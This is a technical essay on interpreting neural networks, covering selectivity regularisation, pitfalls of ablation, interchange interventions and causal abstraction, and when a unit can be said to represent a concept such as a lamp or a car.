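Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation can't show whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. It only shows what happens when a unit disappears from a network that trained with it. They instead controlled selectivity during training by changing the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha \times \text{average class selectivity}$$

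Training penalises selectivity when $\alpha$ is negative and rewards it when $\alpha$ is positive. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of a network for each setting. In a ResNet-18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. With selectivity at 0.12, accuracy was about the same as in the ordinary network. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25% at the most extreme setting. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, they reduced selectivity by a factor of 20 and lost only about two points of accuracy.

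The network might have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units, where the penalty would not apply. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations with the highest class selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, though hardly at all in the last two convolutional layers.

The experiment concerns selectivity for output classes, which is different from selectivity for an intermediate sub-task. Take ten scene categories, five indoor and five outdoor, with a lamp in 80% of the photographs from each indoor category and none in the rest. A perfect lamp detector, with activity 1 for a lamp and 0 otherwise, averages 0.8 for its preferred category. Across the other nine it averages (4 × 0.8)/9, or 0.36. Its class selectivity is

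$$\frac{0.8 - 0.36}{0.8 + 0.36} \approx 0.38$$

A unit that is active only for bedrooms has a selectivity score of 1. A moderate penalty on selectivity would therefore discourage this unit much more than a lamp detector, and might favour detectors that several classes can share. So the higher accuracy of the less selective ResNet-18 is not evidence against lamp detectors.

The extreme setting on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with single-unit detectors. Average selectivity there was about 0.01, so a typical unit's average response to its preferred class was only 2% above its average for the rest. A lamp detector would be more selective than that if lamps were much more common in some classes than in others. So this network seems to have worked with few such detectors in single units. It could still have had units with similar averages across classes whose activity differed in its location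 within the picture.

### When backup units hide real use

Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing one unit may do little damage if others carry the same information. Suppose a classifier has two units that each have activity 1 for a bed, and it outputs "bedroom" whenever their total activity exceeds 0.5. Removing either unit still leaves a total of 1 for a bed, so no output changes. A researcher who tests the units one at a time will conclude that the network uses neither, but removing both shows that it depends on them.

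In this example, the second unit was already doing the same job. Networks can also compensate for a removed part by changing what later parts do, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined a known case in the language model GPT-2, using a task in which the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Removing the attention heads that normally supply the name left most of the correct name's lead over the other name intact, because backup heads took over. The more of the normal heads the researchers removed, the more the backups contributed. When the researchers held the backups at their outputs from the intact network, the backups could no longer compensate, and the lead shrank.

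Removing components one at a time misses more in some networks than in others. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* examined answers that flipped when the researchers removed a whole group of attention heads. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of these answers flipped only when more than one head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, 35.3% did, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Joint ablation is the obvious remedy, but a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs and many more groups of three or more. A practical approach is to remove all the units that match the same concept. For the 2014 scene classifier, that would mean removing its six lamp units together and comparing the damage with that caused by removing each of many random sets of six units.

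Removing a group of components together can do much more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. When Kousar and Zia removed all the blocks of one type from a MambaVision network, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate effects. Any large disturbance might cause some increase, but shuffled changes of the same size caused much less, so most of it came from what the blocks had computed. But for pairs of neighbouring blocks, shuffled changes that kept the alignment between the two blocks' disturbances reproduced most of the increase.

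### When unnatural activity creates false effects

Removing a unit can also change the answer by putting the network into a state that no photograph would produce. Suppose two units, A and B, both have activity 1 for lamps and 0 otherwise. Unit A feeds the "bedroom" output. Unit B feeds only a later unit that computes max(0, A − B) and strongly lowers the "bedroom" score when active. On every real photograph A equals B, so the later unit outputs zero and B has no influence on the answer. Setting B to zero on a photograph with a lamp activates the later unit, and the "bedroom" score falls sharply. The researcher wrongly concludes that the network normally relies on B.

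Taking B's replacement from a photograph without a lamp doesn't help, because B's value there is also zero. The combination of A's and B's values is then unnatural, even though each value is natural on its own. Replacing A and B together, with values from the same photograph, avoids this problem.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing single activity values with natural ones will eventually produce unnatural combinations for almost any arrangement of natural activity. This is often harmless because later layers ignore the difference. But they construct a small circuit in which it matters. Three hidden units, one of them inactive for every natural input, add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. For two class B examples, which normally score 0, they add the average difference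 in activity between the classes. This raises one score to 0.25 through a unit that class A normally uses, and the other to 0.5 entirely through the normally inactive unit. Both answers change as predicted, so you can't tell from the answers alone which change used the network's normal route.

Checking that the replaced activity looks natural may not reveal whether it changed the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models extra routes that stayed silent on all their test sentences. They then replaced activity to try to switch an answer, for example from "he" to "she". On this task, the successful replacements that worked through an added route were, if anything, closer to natural activity than those that worked normally. A better test limits later units to the range of activity they show on natural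 inputs and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test was much less reliable when the added route kept every unit within its natural range and only the combination of activity across units was unusual.

It is unclear how common the problem is in ordinary networks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful replacements depended on later units leaving their natural range. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did. That test searched for a direction that would switch the answer, excluding the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The risk seems greater for methods that search for a successful intervention than for methods that copy activity from another input. None of these checks would catch every unnatural combination.

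### Editing the input

Ablation alone can't separate a lamp detector from the quilt unit described earlier. A better comparison uses two versions of the same photograph, one of them with the lamp painted out. The researcher runs the network on the original photograph but gives the unit the activity it had on the edited one. Invented "bedroom" scores show how the results would differ:

| Run | If the unit detects lamps | If the unit detects quilts |
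|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Photograph with the lamp painted out | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Original photograph, unit set to zero | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Original photograph, unit's activity from the edited copy | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The quilt unit has the same activity in both photographs, so copying that activity from one to the other changes nothing, even though zero ablation of the unit does enormous damage. Copying the lamp unit's activity accounts for 1.0 of the 1.5 points that the score loses when the lamp disappears, so information about the lamp must also reach the output by other routes.

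The edit has to change the sub-task's answer and as little else as possible. Painting out a lamp may leave a smudge, or leave the lamp's light on the wall. Painting out a picture frame of similar size would show how much of the effect comes from the editing itself. Adding lamps to other photographs would test the opposite change. If several units detect lamps, the researcher should also copy their activities together, to avoid combinations like the one in the example of A and B.

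Sometimes the same input can provide both the test and the control. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles, using boards with two cells that each allowed only one digit. Setting the unit for one cell to its mean activity lowered the probability of the correct digit there by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose slightly, whereas general damage to the network would have harmed the predictions for both cells.

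### What a positive result leaves open

If ablating a unit changes the answer more than suitable comparison ablations do, the output depends on that unit, unless the ablation merely activated a route the network doesn't normally use. This dependence doesn't show that the network uses the unit as a detector of the concept it is named after.

The classes that lose accuracy when a unit is removed can suggest what the unit does. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, removing the waterfall unit also lowered accuracy on "fountain" and "hot spring", which fits a role in detecting water. They trained a simple classifier to predict the worst-affected class from a unit's overlap with labelled concepts. The classifier was trained on units from three networks and tested on two others, where it picked the correct class out of 365 for 39% of units, far better than guessing.

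Other patterns are ambiguous. One unit in an AlexNet trained to recognize objects responded to trade signs on white backgrounds, and removing it harmed the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". Many pictures in these classes contain both printed lettering and smooth, brightly painted surfaces, so removing the unit would harm the same classes whichever feature it detects. To find out which one it is, a researcher would need pictures with only one of the features, such as plain white vans and lettering on rough brick.

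## What a detector shows about the network's procedure

Suppose a scene classifier has a unit that passes every test so far. It scores well on lamps, training produced it, and removing it lowers accuracy on bedrooms. It is tempting to conclude that the network recognises bedrooms by first finding lamps, but that conclusion needs four premises:

1. The unit tracks lamps, and not something that tends to accompany them.
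2. The network computes the unit's activity from evidence of a lamp, such as a shade above a stand.
3. Later layers use the unit's activity as information about lamps.
4. This route accounts for much of the decision.

### How the inference can fail

A unit that responds to pleated fabric could cause the same mistake as the quilt unit described earlier, since it would be active on many lampshades. Such a unit is quite plausible, because *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reviews evidence that image classifiers attend to texture more than to shape and use some textures that people ignore. For example, texture can be a reliable clue to a sweater, although people would look at the sleeves.

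A unit can also track lamps as a by-product of detecting something else, much as units in a network trained without music came to track music. A scene classifier might learn a unit for small bright areas in dark surroundings because it helps to identify streets at night. Indoors, the unit would be active on nearly every lit lamp, at the lamp's position in the image. But its inputs would be units for brightness and contrast, which carry no information about shades or stands, so a candle would activate it just as well.

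The connections into a unit may show that the claimed order is backwards. If most of a lamp unit's activity comes from units for beds and bedside tables, the network has used evidence of a bedroom to infer a lamp.

Later layers may also use a unit for something other than its strongest response. Take two invented units, P and Q:

| Photograph contains | P | Q | P − Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 5 | 0 |
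| Car | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The images that most activate P all show dogs, so any method based on the strongest responses would label P a dog detector. But a later unit that computes max(0, P − Q) is active only for cars. If the "car" output depends on that later unit, removing P makes the network fail to recognise cars. A researcher who relied on the "dog detector" label would wrongly conclude that the network recognises cars partly by finding dogs.

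Finally, a lamp route can exist but affect few of the network's answers. Suppose the lamp units add 1 point to the "bedroom" score, while the texture of the bedding adds 5 points through other units. If "bedroom" leads the next category by less than 1 point in only four of 100 photographs of bedrooms with lamps, silencing the lamp units changes only those four answers. The lamp route is a poor description of how the network classified the other 96 photographs. In the 2014 scene classifier, the 115 units that did not detect objects could carry a parallel route like the one for bedding texture.

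### The car detector in InceptionV1

Scores and ablations reveal little about how a unit's activity is computed. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) tried to find out by reading the weights of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet's object labels. These labels include several kinds of car, so a car unit mostly merges output classes. Wheels also have a label, "car wheel". Detecting car windows is a better example of an intermediate sub-task, since they have no label.

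The car unit is in mixed4c, a layer a little past the middle of the network. Like any convolutional unit, it takes input from a small patch of the layer below, with separate weights for each position. Olah and colleagues report that it responds to windows at the top of the patch and wheels at the bottom.

A simplified version shows why the positions matter. Divide the patch into a top and a bottom half. Let the weight from a window unit be 1 in the top half, let the weight from a wheel unit be 1 in the bottom half, and set the other weights to zero. The car unit adds up its inputs, subtracts 1.5 and outputs zero if the result is negative:

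| Photograph | Calculation | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 + 1 − 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Wheels alone | 0 + 1 − 1.5 | 0 |
| Car upside down | 0 + 0 − 1.5 | 0 |

If both weights were 1 in both halves, the upside-down car would also produce 0.5. The weights therefore let us predict how the unit will respond to new pictures. They are also direct evidence that the network computes the unit's activity from parts of cars.

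That evidence is only as good as the names of the earlier units. If the "wheel" unit responds to any dark circle, the car unit looks for dark circles under something like glass. *Zoom In* sets out seven tests for such names and summarises the results for a family of units that detect curves:

| Test | Result for the curve units |
|---|---|
| Generate images that activate the unit as strongly as possible | The images contain curves |
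| Examine photographs over a range of activity | Strong responses go with curves at the expected angle, and moderate ones with less perfect or tilted curves |
| Show artificial curves | The unit responds only near one angle, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotate photographs that activate the unit | Its activity fades as the unit for the next angle becomes active |
| Read the weights into the unit | They form a recognisable method for detecting curves |
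| Examine the later units that it feeds | They detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes |
| Set the weights by hand | The hand-made units behave much like the originals |

Setting the weights by hand is the most demanding test, because a researcher who has misunderstood the method would probably build a unit that behaves differently. But Olah and colleagues left many small weights unexplained, and they could not rule out that something other than a curve occasionally activates these units. They also simplified the weights by multiplying together two successive steps of the network and ignoring a non-linear function between them.

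For the car unit, the essay describes the weights but reports no ablation, hand-made copy or edit to the weights. It therefore gives strong evidence of how the network computes the unit but weak evidence of how much the final answer depends on it. Olah and colleagues say that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. For the car unit, one could swap the top and bottom weights and check whether it then responds more strongly to upside-down cars than to upright ones.

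In the layer after mixed4c, the network has no such dedicated car unit and spreads the information about cars over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs. Someone who started with that layer and named units by the images that activate them most strongly would call these units dog detectors and could easily miss their role in recognising cars. This resembles the example of P and Q, but the essay reports no test of whether later layers recover the car signal.

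The same network has a later unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Such units make weights hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections between those meanings.

Olah's group explain the sharing as superposition, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Earlier experiments that Gale and colleagues describe fit this explanation. Recurrent networks that had to recall several words at once developed units that responded only to one letter or word, while networks trained on one item at a time did not. A network may therefore be more likely to develop a separate unit for a concept if it has to represent several concepts at once.

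*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* presents a more sceptical view of units with several meanings. Three images generated for one unit seemed to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Olah's group would take this as evidence that the unit has several meanings, but the paper argues that it may have none, because the images depend on random starting points and on what people expect to see. Photographs and readable weights would help to settle such a case because neither depends on the generated images.

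### Swapping intermediate results

Researchers can also write a suspected procedure as a short program and test whether the network responds to interventions as the program would. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out the theory behind this approach. A program is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the program corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable.

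Take a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first computes $s = x + y$ and then computes $s + z$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the stored sum should be 3 and the output 6. On (4, 5, 6), the stored sum should be 9 and the output 15. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6), records the activity of the units that supposedly hold $s$, and inserts it into the run on (1, 2, 3). This is called an interchange intervention. If the hypothesis is right, the output is

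$$s(4,5,6) + z(1,2,3) = 9 + 3 = 12$$

A network that gives 12 has passed the test, but these particular inputs can't tell $x + y$ from the other two possible sums. A second swap, using activity from (7, 5, 4), separates them:

| What the units hold | Output after inserting activity from (4, 5, 6) | Output after inserting activity from (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| $x + y$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
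| $y + z$ | 12 | 10 |
| $x$ alone | 9 | 12 |
| The final total | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

The hypothesis also implies that pairs with the same sum should be interchangeable. The numbers 2 and 7 have the same sum as 4 and 5, so inserting the units' activity from (2, 7, 1) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 12 again. If it doesn't, the units hold something more detailed than the sum.

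Many successful swaps are stronger evidence than a correlation, since units could follow $x + y$ perfectly without affecting the output, and swapping them would then leave the output at 6. They are also stronger evidence than an ablation, because a swap tests whether the output changes to an exact predicted value. Removing units that hold only $x$ would also damage the answer, and the damage alone would not show what those units held.

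Researchers usually report the share of swaps that come out as predicted:

$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy} = \frac{\text{swaps with the predicted output}}{\text{all swaps tested}}$$

This number should be compared with the match rate expected by chance. Three digits from 0 to 9 have 28 possible sums, so accidental matches are fairly rare. With a yes-or-no answer, random guesses match about half the time, though they would match 20 predictions in a row only about once in a million attempts.

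Geiger and colleagues illustrate the theory with a test of abstract reasoning that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural program checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

A small network adapted from their hand-built example shows how units can hold these intermediate answers. Each object is a 0 or a 1. Two hidden units compare the first pair:

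$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$$

Both are zero if the objects match, and one of them is 1 if they differ. Units $h_3$ and $h_4$ do the same for the second pair. Writing $d = h_1 + h_2$ and $e = h_3 + h_4$, later layers compute

$$\max\big(0,\; |d - e| - 0.99\,(d + e)\big)$$

The result is 0 for "yes" and 0.01 for "no". On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), only the second pair differs, so the answer is "no". Suppose the researcher inserts $h_1$ and $h_2$ from a run in which the first pair was (0, 1). These units then have activities 0 and 1, both pairs count as different, and the answer becomes "yes", as the program predicts. The two units together encode whether the first pair matches. Inserting $h_1$ alone changes nothing here, because its activity is 0 in both runs.

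In trained networks, a program's variables tend to line up less neatly with hidden units. Geiger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a network that had learned this task from examples. The researchers could not match the program's variables to any sets of hidden units, but after rotating the layer's activity, they could match them to groups of the new directions. A network can therefore follow a procedure with a clear intermediate answer without having a unit that detects it.

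Researchers can apply the method to a lamp unit, but they have to state what the network does with the information, because the claim that it "uses lamps" is too vague to predict a particular answer. They could hypothesize, for example, that a lamp adds the same amount to the bedroom score whatever else is in the room. Swaps between photographs could prove that hypothesis wrong.

### Matching any network to any program

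A search over rotations can find intermediate answers that a search over single units misses. More flexible mappings could find others, but they can also seem to show procedures that the network doesn't have.

Geiger and colleagues give the simple example of an alternative circuit for the two-pair task. One variable stores whether the first pair matches, and another stores the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects and copies to the output. The circuit doesn't store whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from these two variables, because the second pair matches if they are both "yes" or both "no". A mapping that includes this calculation makes the circuit look like the two-step program.

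The interventions needed for the match are a reason for caution, because changing only the answer for the first pair requires a researcher to overwrite one variable and also replace the rule that calculates the other. Geiger and colleagues ask whether such a circuit should count as carrying out the two-step program at all.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the mapping can be any reversible function of each layer's activity, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task, for all swaps built from real inputs. The proof assumes that

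- the possible inputs can be counted, as digital images and sentences can
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer
- some pattern of activity in each layer can produce each possible output
- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables
- the network solves the task.

The assumptions about distinct activity and possible outputs explain most of the result. If every input produces its own pattern of activity, the pattern identifies the input, and a flexible enough mapping can look up the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the mapping can convert the result into a pattern that makes the network give the predicted answer. The mapping therefore does the calculation, and the network supplies only a unique code for each input and a way to produce each output.

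Sutter and colleagues also tested whether researchers could find such mappings in practice. They trained mappings to make the results of swaps agree with an algorithm, then scored them on new swaps. The simplest mapping used sets of individual units, another rotated the layer's activity, and the most flexible was a neural network that could run in reverse. On the two-pair task, the most flexible mapping was over 80% accurate for a network with random weights.

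The results for language models were more extreme. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. Under a flexible mapping, models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly. Two small trained models that had failed to learn the task also matched it, though less well than before training.

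The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible mapping was nearly perfect at every stage, even before training. The simple linear mapping was nearly perfect only for the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's improvement. This makes the linear mapping seem more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that intuition. Even the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

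New data can expose some of these false matches. The flexible mapping scored poorly on sentences with names absent from its training data, a problem that held-out sentences with familiar names had not revealed. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect mapping exists, not that it can be learned from limited data or that a learned mapping will work on new inputs. Researchers should therefore test a mapping on inputs that differ systematically from those used to find it, and repeat the search on an untrained network.

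Another reply is to restrict the mappings. Geiger and colleagues define whether a network carries out a program relative to a permitted class of mappings. They argue that the choice of class should depend on what we want the explanation to do, especially how well it predicts behaviour in new cases. Rotations were enough for their trained network on the two-pair task, and they knew of no pretrained large language model in which researchers had found a causal variable with a non-linear code.

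But researchers who allow only linear mappings could miss real procedures. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. They stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the activity along that direction. A single direction could therefore hold several positions at once, which a linear method can't separate. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to choose the class of mappings case by case.

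The objection barely applies to swaps that copy the activity of a single named unit from one photograph to another, because they use no fitted mapping that could do the calculation. However, a failed swap of this kind may mean only that the network stores the information elsewhere, since mappings to individual units generally scored worst in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues.

### Doing the usual work of a concept

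A unit could pass a swap test for lamps and still do much less than the concept of a lamp does for a person. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* sets two conditions for a part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept applies, and removing or changing the part must remove or change the concept's functional role in the prediction.

The paper argues that single units usually fail both conditions. It cites the low overlap scores in Network Dissection for the first condition and, for the second, the finding that removing a unit lowered accuracy on individual classes by only about 8% on average. It also predicts that removing all 37 units that match "aeroplane" in one ResNet would do little damage to the network's ability to detect aeroplanes.

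That prediction looks doubtful, since removing the 20 most important units for "ski resort" from another network left it barely able to recognise ski resorts. But the researchers chose those units for their effect on accuracy, not for the objects they were named after. A fairer test would be to remove all the aeroplane units and measure accuracy on airports, runways and hangars.

Part of the argument would still hold even if the effects were large. People know that a lamp can be switched off and that a shop window full of lamps is not a bedroom, whereas a unit in a scene classifier only has to raise some scores and lower others. The paper also discusses a classifier that labeled a panda a gibbon after someone added noise too faint to see. A person would trust the animal's shape over any odd texture, so even a network with a panda-shape detector may give it less weight than people give to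 shape. The paper cites the term "functional concept proxy" for something that stands in for a concept in certain contexts but lacks its meaning and its relations to other concepts. A lamp unit could easily be such a proxy.

A proxy can still be useful. Geiger and colleagues require that a representation carry information about some property, that the system use that information, and that the representation can be wrong. The third condition matters for explaining errors. Suppose a network follows the two-pair program except that it treats one pair of different objects as matching. A more complicated program with that exception built in would fit the network perfectly. The simpler program fits slightly less well, but it shows which intermediate answer is wrong and why the final answer is wrong too.

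A unit that only partly matches a concept can still be useful, as in an example from the case against representation in single units, where an image classifier may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in such a network that follows snow fairly well but also responds to white sand. It would be a poor snow detector by most scores, and it has nothing to do with cold or melting. Yet the researcher could use it to predict that the network will mistake huskies in snow for wolves, wolves on grass for huskies, and huskies on a white beach for wolves.

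The match also suggests removing the unit's connection to the "wolf" output by setting its weight to zero. This edit should correct the network's label for many huskies in snow, but also make it mislabel some wolves in snow that it had labeled correctly for the wrong reason. If the edit corrects the labels for huskies on the beach but not for those in snow, the researcher has misnamed the unit.
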